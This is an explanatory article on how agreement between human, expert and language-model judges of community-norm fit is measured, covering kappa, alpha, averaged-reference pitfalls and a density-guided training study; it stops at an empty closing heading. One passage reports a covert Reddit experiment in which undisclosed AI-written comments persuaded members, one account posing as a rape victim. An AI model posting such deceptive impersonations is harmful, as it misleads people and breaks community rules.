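# How far human, expert and AI judges agree on whether AI outputs fit community norms

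## Community norms and the people and models that judge them

Language models now write answers in communities such as support forums, encyclopedias and patient groups, each with its own idea of a good answer. A completely accurate answer can still fail to fit the community. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, give the example of a question about weight loss, which calls for different replies in a medical advice forum, a peer support group and an academic forum.

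In the medical forum, a good answer might ask about medication and existing illness, then give a safe rate of weight loss. If the support group is for people recovering from an eating disorder, the same figures could do harm there, and a fitting reply would more likely begin with how the person is feeling and leave the numbers out. Academics would want to know which trials the advice rests on, and would find the sympathy odd. The facts about the human body are the same everywhere, but what the words mean to readers and the damage they can do depend on the community.

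A member of the community, a paid outsider, a doctor or another language model may judge whether an AI's answer fits the community's norms. We should be clear about what these judges are judging before asking how far they agree.

A community norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what is acceptable or fitting in a particular group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) similarly describes norms as a group's rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which need not be written down. A norm is more than a common habit or an opinion about what people should do. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of their neighbours, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out. The same entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's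 account, in which people follow a social norm provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too.

Norms therefore rest partly on beliefs about other people, and those beliefs can be wrong. The entry describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Anyone who collects judgements of fit faces this problem, because the same person can honestly give different answers to "is this reply acceptable to you?" and "would your group accept this reply?"

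### What members do, what they approve of and what the rules say

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). They studied littering partly because it is easy to observe and most people disapprove of it. They either littered the floor of a parking garage or swept it clean, put a handbill under each windscreen wiper and watched what drivers did with it. Drivers threw the handbill down more often when the floor was already littered, although the general disapproval of littering was the same in both conditions.

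Online communities also have written rules. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) treats these as one form of injunctive norm, in which approval and disapproval are written down. Reddit is made up of topic forums called subreddits. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), company employees enforce the site-wide policy, volunteer moderators enforce each subreddit's own rules, and ordinary members decide how many people see a post by voting it up or down.

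A community's written rules may not match what its members approve of. *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) describes r/Indieheads, where the rules limit how often people may post and require particular titles and tags. These rules keep the feed tidy, but they also exclude the amateur performances and chit-chat that make a forum feel personal. In a small subreddit, shared habits can take the place of written rules. Wikipedia has many written policies and guidelines, but they describe agreed good practice and are generally not hard-and-fast rules.

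An experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with nearly four million users, showed that a community's behaviour, approval and rules can differ. Members post an opinion they are willing to reconsider and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran accounts there that posted comments written by language models. On some posts they used a model further trained on past delta-winning comments so that its replies would match the community's style and implicit norms, according to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Members gave the accounts deltas and upvotes, and the researchers report that nobody on the forum voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

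The subreddit bars bots and undisclosed AI text. The researchers admitted breaking its rules in a note published in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025). After the researchers disclosed the experiment, the moderators said they would have refused permission (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

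Judged by the votes, the comments fit the community's norms. Under the rules they could not have fit, however they were worded, because the objection was to who wrote them and how. It is harder to say whether members approved, because they upvoted the text before they knew its origin and were angry afterwards. One of the accounts had posed as a victim of rape. Most studies show their judges only the text, and a judge who sees only the text of such a comment cannot tell that the person in it does not exist.

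### Who does the judging

A judge is any person or model that rates outputs or chooses between two of them. Researchers usually work with a panel, a set of judges of one kind who all rate the same items.

Community members have learned their group's unwritten norms by taking part, including some they might struggle to put into words, such as which well-meant phrase marks someone as a newcomer. Researchers can recruit them to rate answers or use their votes on the community's site. Votes are plentiful but hard to interpret, because a comment may do well for its timing, its content or its tone. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) try to isolate tone by having a model rewrite a comment along only one dimension ("ty!" becomes "thank you") and then predicting how the community's votes would change. Votes also leave out silent readers and members who quit, which is one reason Gerard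 and Volkova treat acceptance by a community as a description of its practice and not as endorsement.

A crowdworker is a paid online rater whom researchers recruit without regard to community membership or expertise. Crowdworkers are quick to hire and can apply a definition they are given. Most have never read the forum in question, so they can only judge whether a reply would fit there by whether it seems polite and helpful to them, and some communities value neither quality. Whether outsiders have the standing to judge at all is also disputed. *Can AI Change Your View?* raises the further concern that crowdworkers in experiments may react differently from people browsing a forum because they are being paid and know they are being observed.

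An expert is a judge whom researchers choose for their training or role, and experts can have very little in common. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) studied AI replies to people recovering from opioid use. Its experts were three of its authors, who had clinical knowledge and experience with data from health forums. Such experts can catch a soothing reply that would delay someone's treatment, even though other members might well upvote it.

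Moderators are experts on the rules and how a team applies them. *Coordination and Collaboration* (2022), a study of volunteer moderators in live-streaming communities, reports that they follow written rules as well as norms that exist only within the moderation team or the small community around it. The experts in *Can AI Change Your View?* are active members who had already earned at least 30 deltas, which makes them experts on what persuades people in that community. A member with this expertise may still be badly wrong about methadone, and a clinician who knows the subject may never have read the subreddit. When a study finds that "experts" liked an answer, readers therefore need to know what those people were experts in.

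A model judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to rate or compare outputs, an approach often called "LLM-as-a-judge". It costs little to run and is available at any hour, and its training text may include years of posts from the forum whose norms it is applying. But it has never taken part in the forum or been corrected by a member for getting the tone wrong, and what it learned about the forum may be out of date or mixed with what it learned about similar ones. Its judgments depend heavily on what the prompt supplies.

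### How a judgement gets recorded

The simplest format is the standalone rating, a score given to one output by itself, such as 4 out of 5 for fit. It can show that an answer is not good enough, whatever the alternatives were. But raters use scales differently, so two people with the same opinion of an answer may give it a 4 and a 3.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, so judges don't need to agree on what a score of 4 means. Results are usually summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins. A win rate means little unless the opponent is named, because the same system might win 60% of comparisons against a weak model and 30% against replies by real members. A system could also win 90% of its comparisons even if the forum would have rejected both outputs each time.

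Researchers can combine the formats. Park and colleagues had one model roughly sort comments on a five-point scale. A stronger model then compared 1,250 pairs of comments and chose which comment in each pair showed more of a quality such as formality or sarcasm. They trained a small classifier on those choices and converted its win rates into a numerical score for each comment.

A rubric breaks "fit" into parts, and the judge scores each one. Mittal and colleagues gave their model judge a list of norms for health forums, and it returned a 1 for each norm that a reply followed. The norms they took from written rules include avoiding prescriptive guidance and respecting anonymity. A rubric shows where a reply went wrong, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to list, and unwritten norms are the most likely to be missing.

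### Running a model judge

A developer sets up a model judge by writing a prompt. *LLJ Cards*, a guide to good practice (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual parts: an instruction, a criterion with or without its definition, sometimes worked examples, and the required output format. Some prompts also assign the model a role or include a human-written answer as a benchmark.

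Gerard and Volkova use a typical procedure for pairwise judging. Three commercial models compare pairs of replies on relevance, which is whether a reply suits the prompt and the community's norms, and authenticity, which is whether it matches the community's characteristic tone, framing and way of interacting. Each model judges each pair three times, with the order of the two replies randomised, and the nine judgements form one pooled verdict.

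Repeated calls reduce the effect of randomness in a model's output, and pooling across models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. Randomising the order of the replies stops a preference for the first reply from systematically helping one system. With only three calls, though, there is a one-in-four chance that a given model sees the same order every time. This evens out over thousands of pairs but may not for a single pair, so showing both orders equally often is safer. Pooling cannot remove a mistake that all three models share, such as taking a forum's blunt humour for hostility, and their nine votes will make the error look more certain.

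For their yes-or-no labels, Mittal and colleagues instead set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. They also chose a judge from a different model family than the model that wrote the replies, to avoid possible bias.

Developers then turn the model's output into a score, often by just reading off the label. Some instead use the probabilities behind the label, a method that Chehbouni and colleagues describe. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to answering "1" and 0.2 to answering "2", the strength of its preference for the first reply is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Unlike the label alone, this score distinguishes a clear preference from a near tie.

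Model judges have some well-known biases. Order bias favours a reply because of its position in the prompt. Length bias favours the longer reply even when the extra words add nothing. Own-style bias, or self-preference, favours text that resembles the judge's own writing. These biases may be a bigger problem for judging community fit than for judging answers to general questions, because in many forums the fitting reply is two lines long and reads nothing like a chatbot's.

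Still, model judges are attractive because a developer who wants to know whether a system fits a community can afford thousands of model judgements but perhaps only a few hundred human ones. Gerard and Volkova collected expert judgements on 200 examples, 50 for each of four communities, with three experts per community, and used model judges for the large-scale comparison. What has to be true for model judgements to stand in for human judgements that were never made?

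The sample of a few hundred must come from people who know the subject, whether that is medicine, the rules or the practice, and it must resemble the cases the model will later judge alone, including the hard ones. A good record elsewhere is not enough. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that users often assume earlier studies have validated a model judge and use it in a new setting without checking it again. The model should also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is harder to measure than it sounds.

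A model judge's errors also must not all favour the same system. Suppose people compare a new system with an old one on 200 pairs of outputs and prefer each system half the time, while a model judge disagrees with them on 40 pairs. If those errors favour each system equally, the new system's win rate stays at 50%. If they all favour the new system, its win rate rises to 70%, and the developer ships it even though people don't prefer it.

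## Measures of agreement and what they hide

To find out whether a model judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, researchers need to measure both kinds of agreement. Both results depend on which statistic they choose and whose judgement they use as the reference. A careless choice can make a model seem better than a human judge when it is worse.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

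Raw agreement is the share of items to which two judges give the same label. If they compare 100 pairs of replies and pick the same winner in 78, their raw agreement is 0.78. Some of that agreement is expected by chance. Two judges who toss coins will agree on about half of all pairwise comparisons, and two who choose at random among three options, such as "A", "B" and "tie", will agree on about a third. Artstein and Poesio (2008) therefore warn against comparing raw agreement across studies in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*.

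Lopsided labels inflate the figure further. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of items, so real judges with 90% agreement would be doing slightly worse than chance. In a separate chapter, Artstein describes a search for gene-renaming passages, which make up about 200 of the 19,000 tokens (roughly, words) in a text. Two annotators who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree that 98% of the text contains no such passage. Similarly, when most posts break no rule, two moderators could have very high agreement without ever removing the same post.

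Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides two judges' actual gain over chance agreement by the largest gain possible. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. Multiplying the two judges' relative frequencies for each label and adding up the products gives chance agreement.

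If two judges agree on 78 of 100 pairs and each prefers system A 80 times, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.10 / 0.32, or 0.31. If each prefers A 50 times instead, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.28 / 0.50, or 0.56.

| | Each judge prefers A 80 times | Each judge prefers A 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 69 | 39 |
| Both prefer B | 9 | 39 |
| They differ | 22 | 22 |
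| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The difference in kappa reflects how often the judges agree on B. In the lopsided case, each judge picks B 20 times, but only 9 of those picks coincide, compared with 39 of 50 in the balanced case.

Some statisticians rightly complain that kappa is hard to interpret when labels are very lopsided. On a forum where nearly every reply fits, a few slips on the rare bad ones can give two careful judges a low kappa. But raw agreement is a worse measure in these cases. The simplest protection is to publish the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate either figure.

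Kappa can also rise when judges disagree about how often a system wins. Suppose two judges agree on 66 of 100 pairs. If both prefer A 70 times, chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is 0.19. If one prefers A 70 times and the other only 40 times, chance agreement drops to 0.46 and kappa rises to 0.37, although the judges now differ by 30 points on A's win rate. A developer would surely want to know about that difference, which can't be seen from kappa alone.

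### Near misses, large panels and missing ratings

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats scores of 5 and 4 as just as large a disagreement as scores of 5 and 1. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, often the squared difference between the two scores, so 5 and 4 get a penalty of 1, while 5 and 1 get a penalty of 16. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

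Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows how to compute alpha for any number of judges and several kinds of scale, even when some ratings are missing. The last feature helps in community studies, where volunteers seldom rate every item. The calculation excludes any item with only one rating, because there is nothing to compare it with.

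Krippendorff's alpha depends a good deal on the type of scale assumed. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5 and leave 7 of the 48 ratings blank. Alpha is 0.743 if the numbers are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced quantities. The last two values are higher because near misses then count as partial agreement. A published alpha therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale was assumed.

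Alpha estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's labels, which makes sense if the judges are interchangeable, as crowdworkers from one pool roughly are. Kappa keeps each judge's label frequencies separate, which suits a comparison between a model and a person. The two values are often close. For the judges who each preferred A 80 times, for example, alpha is 0.32.

A single alpha for a whole panel can hide a split in the community. Suppose two panels of ten members label replies as fitting or not fitting, and use both labels equally often. The first panel is split into two camps of five, with perfect agreement within each camp and only chance agreement between them. Members of the second panel share one standard, but each mislabels one reply in six at random. Alpha is about 0.44 for both panels. More careful rating would improve agreement in the second panel, but not in the first, where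 the camps hold different norms. A grid showing the agreement between every pair of members would distinguish the two cases.

### Correlation ignores how high the scores are

For standalone ratings on a longer scale, researchers often report Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. They convert each judge's scores into distances from that judge's own average, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), and then average the products of the paired distances. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on how each judge orders the items.

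Pearson correlation ignores each judge's average score, so a judge who adds 20 points to every score has the same correlation as before. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, Llama-3-8B scored the answers 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen2.5-7B about 9.5 points higher. Their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340, and would be the same if those gaps were subtracted from every score the models gave.

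Tiwari therefore also reports signed bias (the average of model score minus human score) and mean absolute error (the average size of the gap in either direction). The mean absolute error is 27.7 points for Llama and 18.6 for Qwen. A 23-point bias would matter to a forum that automatically posted every answer scoring above 60, but not to one that only wanted the best of five drafts, provided the model ranked the drafts correctly.

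Tiwari also had each model score every answer three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%, despite their weak agreement with people. Much stronger judges are now available, but self-consistency would still be poor evidence that they agree with people, since a judge that gave every answer a 70 would be perfectly consistent.

The choice between correlation and weighted kappa can change how good a model looks. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for five models and three people who rated the same answers in eight Indian languages. For ratings of how well an answer did its task, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and a person and 0.474 between two people, so the models reached 88% of the human level. With squared-distance weighted kappa, the figures were 0.339 and 0.464,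 which puts the models at 73%.

The gap arises because this kind of weighted kappa equals Pearson correlation when two judges' scores have the same average and spread, and falls below it as the averages or spreads diverge. The models' scores had only about 69% of the spread of a human rater's. This difference alone would lower 0.418 to roughly 0.39, so the models' average scores probably differed from people's as well.

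### Agreeing on items and agreeing on systems

Developers often care less about single replies than about which system is better overall. A model judge can agree with people about single replies but not about which system is better, or the reverse.

Two judges can have equal win rates without agreeing on individual items more often than chance. Suppose they compare systems A and B on 100 prompts, and each gives A a 60% win rate. If they choose independently, they should both pick A about 36 times and both pick B about 16 times. They would then agree on about 52 pairs, the number expected by chance, so kappa would be about 0. Two judges with these win rates could agree on anywhere from 20 pairs to all 100. A model that reproduces a community's win rates may therefore be useless for choosing which reply to post.

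Two judges can agree on most items and still disagree on which system wins, because one judge may favour the same system in all of their few disagreements. If they agree on 90 of 100 pairs and the first judge prefers system A in the other 10, A could win 55 pairs according to the first judge and 45 according to the second. They would then name different winners despite a kappa of 0.80.

With more than two systems, researchers can average each judge's scores for each system and correlate these averages between judges. Random errors largely cancel over hundreds of items, so this correlation is often much higher than the one for single items. But it has only one data point per system. If a study compares six systems and one of them writes gibberish, almost any two judges will appear to agree, even if they would rank the other five quite differently.

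A panel's ranking is worth matching only if the panel can distinguish between the systems. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) computed how much of the variation in ratings of 1,600 news summaries, 100 from each of 16 systems, came from differences between the systems. These differences accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality rated, but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than random shuffling would produce. A ranking built from those crowd ratings would be mostly noise, and reproducing it would provide no useful information about the systems.

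### An averaged reference flatters the model

Studies often score a model against the average of several raters, then compare that score with how well individual raters agree with each other. This comparison is unfair to the raters because averaging cancels some of their moods, mistakes and personal tastes, which makes the average easier to match than any one person.

The size of the advantage follows from a short calculation. Put every rater's scores on the same scale, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two raters. The average of k raters has a variance of (1 + (k−1)r)/k, which is less than 1 unless the raters agree perfectly. The model varies together with the average exactly as much as it does with a typical single rater. Dividing by the smaller spread therefore raises its correlation:

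correlation with the average = correlation with one rater × √(k / (1 + (k−1)r))

With the published values, averaging three raters' scores multiplies the model's correlation by 1.24, raising it from 0.418 to 0.519. This exceeds the human figure of r = 0.474, although the model's scores are the same as before. The correlation for a person who is not part of the average rises by the same factor, as the right-hand column shows.

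| Raters in the average | Model | A person outside the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.552 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.623 |
| No limit | 0.607 | 0.688 |

In every row, the model's figure is 88% of the human figure. The model appears to outperform humans only when a study compares its figure from a lower row with the human figure from the top row.

The remedy is to hold out one rater and score that rater and the model against the same others. Mukherjee and colleagues average two of their three raters, score the third rater and each model against that average, and repeat until every rater has been held out. They express the results as angles, which convert to the correlations in the table's second row, about 0.49 for the models and 0.55 for the held-out rater. A researcher can also avoid averages by comparing every judge with one rater at a time.

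Majority votes have the same effect on yes-or-no labels. Suppose the two labels are equally common, each reply has a right one, and every person and the model choose it 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 68% of replies. The model agrees with the majority of three people on about 74%, so it seems better than a person even though it is equally accurate. If the study scores a person against a majority that includes their own vote, the person agrees with it on 84% of replies, and the model seems worse. Holding out the person being scored from a group of three leaves two raters, who may tie, so studies that rely on majority votes do better with at least four raters.

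Averaging the judgments of several models needs the same care, because a pool of five models has an advantage over a single held-out person. Tests of whether a model can replace human judges also have to specify which people the model is compared with and under what conditions.

### The ceiling set by a panel's reliability

Even a perfect judge cannot correlate perfectly with a noisy panel. The reliability of a panel's average is the correlation to expect between it and the average of another panel of the same size and kind. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates it from the correlation r between single raters:

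reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k−1)r)

The highest correlation a judge can expect with a panel's average rating is the square root of the reliability of that average. With a single-rater reliability of r = 0.474, the ceiling is 0.69 for a panel of one rater, 0.85 for three and 0.90 for five.

The ceiling on a model's agreement with one rater is 0.69, well above the 0.474 at which two people agree. A model can therefore exceed inter-human agreement, though people often talk as if that were the limit. When two people rate the same replies, both add noise. A model that tracked their shared view without adding noise would agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. A model that beats the human figure in a fair comparison may still be far from the ceiling.

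Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well it tracks the view the raters share. The models' correlations of 0.418 with one rater and 0.519 with the average of three both become 0.61. The corresponding figure for an individual person is 0.69. The correction at least allows a fair comparison between studies with panels of different sizes, as long as the estimate of r is sound.

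It also assumes that raters disagree because of noise, which is a strong assumption when they are judging norms. In the earlier example of a community with two camps of five, a model that reproduced one camp's judgements perfectly would correlate 0.71 with the average of all ten members, against a ceiling of 0.94. It would look like a mediocre judge for the whole community, although it would match half the members perfectly and be no use to the other half.

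A reliable panel can still be consistently wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice, so their agreement doesn't show that they described it correctly. In the panels Narayanan studied, the experts' average coherence rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' 0.83, but the two averages correlated only 0.04 with each other. Correcting for noise barely changes that correlation, so a model that agreed well with one panel could hardly agree well with the other.

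### Comparing one panel with another

A researcher who wants to know whether crowdworkers can stand in for community members needs to compare a panel of each. Low agreement between the panels could mean that they hold different standards, or that community members disagree just as much among themselves.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, separate these explanations. They extend kappa by forming every possible pair of ratings in which one rating comes from each panel and both concern the same item. Cross-kappa is 1 minus the observed disagreement in those pairs, divided by the disagreement expected if the items were matched at random. They then divide it by the geometric mean of the two panels' internal agreement, which is the square root of their product:

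normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within panel X × agreement within panel Y)

A value near 1 means people from different panels agree about as well as people from the same panel do, while a value near 0 means we can't infer anything about one panel from the agreement within the other.

They tried the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur using the same clips and template.

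| Emotion and cities | Agreement within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Awe and contentment both have a cross-kappa close to zero, but for very different reasons. Raters in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agreed on awe even within their own city, so most of the disagreement between the cities was already present within each one. Raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed reasonably well within each city about which faces showed contentment, but raters in the two cities chose different faces. Someone who checked only agreement within each city would have thought the contentment labels were more reliable.

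The same interpretation applies to community norms. If members of a patient group agree with each other about which replies fit, and crowdworkers also agree with each other, but cross-kappa between the two panels is near zero, the crowdworkers are applying a different standard. Hiring more of them will only measure that standard more precisely. If the members of each panel disagree among themselves, the question may be vague or the replies hard to judge, so it would be premature to blame the crowdworkers. The method needs at least two ratings per item from each panel, so it does not work for a study that asked only one moderator and one crowdworker.

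The normalised value becomes unreliable when internal agreement is very low. For awe, an error of 0.02 in cross-kappa would move it by about 0.17. Wong and colleagues had no standard formula for confidence intervals and suggest estimating them by resampling the data. A high normalised value also does not show whether one rater is enough. Awe's 0.69 indicates that the two cities' average ratings are fairly similar, but a single person's rating of awe would still be nearly worthless.

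### Why "moderate" should not decide anything

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually following Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for an example in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patients' records, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

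The labels have since become a standard for publication. According to Wong and colleagues, journals typically expect a kappa or alpha of at least 0.6. They report that agreement on whether online comments are toxic usually falls between 0.2 and 0.4, and agreement on user preferences between 0.3 and 0.5. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would rule out most research on questions like these, including much of the research on community norms. It could also lead researchers to write narrow guidelines that raise agreement by telling raters to ignore whatever is hard to judge.

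The examples above show how little the verbal labels for kappa convey. Two judges who agree on 78 of 100 pairs have "fair" agreement if A wins 80% of the time and "moderate" agreement if it wins half the time. Judges with "substantial" agreement can still name different winners. With only 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.31 can't be placed in any one band, because its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.57, or from "slight" to "moderate".

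*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes, in discussing rival sets of labels, that what counts as good agreement depends on how the judgements will be used. A model judge with a kappa of 0.4 may be adequate for choosing between two harmless replies on a music forum, especially if members reach only 0.45 among themselves. A kappa of 0.7 could be too low for screening replies to people in recovery from opioid use, if the few disagreements include the replies that would delay someone's treatment.

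## Judging a model that was trained to fit a community

Developers usually fit a language model to a community by training it on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. Few communities have such pairs, and collecting them can do harm. People in an eating disorder forum, for example, would have to read and rank replies that might set back their recovery. Gerard and Volkova developed density-guided response optimization, which is meant to infer a community's preferences from the replies it has already accepted. They evaluated the results first against members' votes and then with model judges and experts, and each comparison supports a different conclusion.

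### Reddit votes as preference data

Some communities leave a usable record of their preferences. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from Reddit votes. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and a label marks the one readers preferred.

Raw scores are a poor guide to which comment a community prefers, because early comments get more views and therefore more votes. The Stanford team counted a comment as preferred only if it had the higher score despite arriving later. This removes the advantage of being early, but it doesn't remove herding. Scores are public, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score, so members voting in private might have chosen differently.

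The team also kept only comments with more upvotes than downvotes. Both comments in each pair therefore had some approval, so the dataset shows which one did better but doesn't show which replies a community would reject. The team warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual, and advises against using the labels to train a model to avoid harm.

A large model trained on these pairs picks the winner 72% to 73% of the time overall, and 65% to 80% on individual subreddits. The team expects a model trained on one subreddit to do poorly on an unrelated one, for example if it was trained on cooking and then judged answers about cars.

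### How density-guided training works

Gerard and Volkova wanted a method for communities without preference labels. They start with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new prompt, they find the 150 most similar prompts in the community's history and collect the replies that the community accepted there. They then measure how densely those accepted replies lie around each candidate reply:

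density of a candidate = average of exp(−d² / 2σ²) over the accepted replies

Here d is the distance from the candidate to one accepted reply, and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose there are only three accepted replies. If they lie 0.5σ, 1σ and 1.5σ from candidate A, its density is 0.60. If they lie 1.5σ, 2σ and 2.5σ from candidate B, its density is 0.17. The method therefore treats A as the preferred reply.

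The model is then trained on many such pairs, which nobody has to label, using direct preference optimization. This standard method makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one while limiting how far the model drifts from where it started.

The method gives high scores to replies that are typical of what the community accepts in similar situations. That is often what fitting in means, but an excellent, unusual reply would get a low score. The scores also depend on what counts as acceptance. Gerard and Volkova used upvotes and comment depth on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, replies and continued threads on specialised forums, and likes and reposts on VKontakte (VK), a Russian-language social network. Some of these signals are ambiguous. For example, a post in a support group may draw many replies because it has alarmed people.

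Density also becomes meaningless when both candidates are far from anything the community has accepted. In one of Gerard and Volkova's examples, someone argues that the weight-loss drug semaglutide is not necessarily unsafe when it comes from a compounding pharmacy. One candidate reply asks whether there really is a shortage of the drug, and the other defines the keto diet. The method ranked the keto definition higher, and training on that pair would teach the model nothing useful about the community.

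### Testing density against votes

Gerard and Volkova used the Stanford pairs to test whether density tracks preferences. They hid the labels, calculated the density of both comments in each pair, and counted how often the denser comment had more votes. They compared this method with a global version, which ignores the prompt and measures density among 1,000 randomly chosen replies, and with a reward model trained on labelled pairs.

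| Subreddit | Test pairs | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 395 | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 1,544 | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 2,563 | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 164 | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 188 | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 49% | 65% | 72% |

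Random guessing would score 50%. Averaged over the seven subreddits, local density scores 64% and the supervised model 72%, so density achieves nearly two-thirds of the supervised model's gain over chance without using any labels. That is impressive for such a simple measure, although on r/askculinary it is not much better than guessing. The comparison doesn't include an even simpler rule, such as always picking the longer reply, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from community norms.

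Accuracy was higher where one comment had beaten the other by a wider margin. Gerard and Volkova grouped the pairs by the ratio of the two scores and found a rank correlation of 0.48 between a group's ratio and its accuracy. Within single subreddits the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 and was statistically significant in four of the seven. If voters like long replies, a rule that always picked the longer one would also do best where the margin was widest. The pattern therefore does not rule out a measure that favours certain replies regardless of context, although Gerard and Volkova argue that it does.

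Predicting votes is only a step towards writing replies that fit. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained reward models on Reddit comments and used them to train language models. A reward model that also received Reddit metadata predicted votes better than one that saw only the conversation, but the language models trained with it were worse. Factual accuracy fell in every condition, even when the language model was trained only on ordinary chat data and Reddit data influenced it only through the reward model. Scott and Roberts measured all this with standard benchmarks and did not ask community members what they thought.

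### Judging replies in communities without labels

Gerard and Volkova then applied their method to four communities with no preference labels. Three were eating disorder support groups, on Reddit, on Twitter and in specialised forums, and the fourth was a VK community that documents an armed conflict. They trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and compared it with three alternatives: a base model with no community training, a model given examples of the community's replies in its prompt, and a model with plain fine-tuning, which learns to imitate community text without preferred and rejected pairs.

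Gerard and Volkova's three model judges then compared the replies for relevance and authenticity. These are the win rates for the density-guided model:

| Community | Against the base model | Against examples in the prompt | Against plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
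| Conflict, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The wide lead over the base model mostly confirms that training on a community's text helps. The last column is a better test of density because it compares against plain fine-tuning, which uses the same text. The lead there is only 4 to 8 points.

The win rate for the Reddit group is in doubt because Gerard and Volkova give 53.8% in their table but 58.8% in the text, where they report p below 0.001. With the table's margin of error of 3.1 points, a win rate of 53.8% would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the reported p-value fits the higher figure. The density-guided model is ahead either way, but at 53.8% its lead over an even split is only slightly larger than the margin of error.

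Gerard and Volkova also print some of the replies. The base model offered someone about to binge general reassurance that everything would be okay. The density-guided model acknowledged the progress the person had already made and suggested pausing to check what they needed. The second reply is clearly better, but a general-purpose chatbot might well have written it, and it's hard to tell from the text alone whether members would think it sounded like one of them.

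### Are the model judges as reliable as one more expert?

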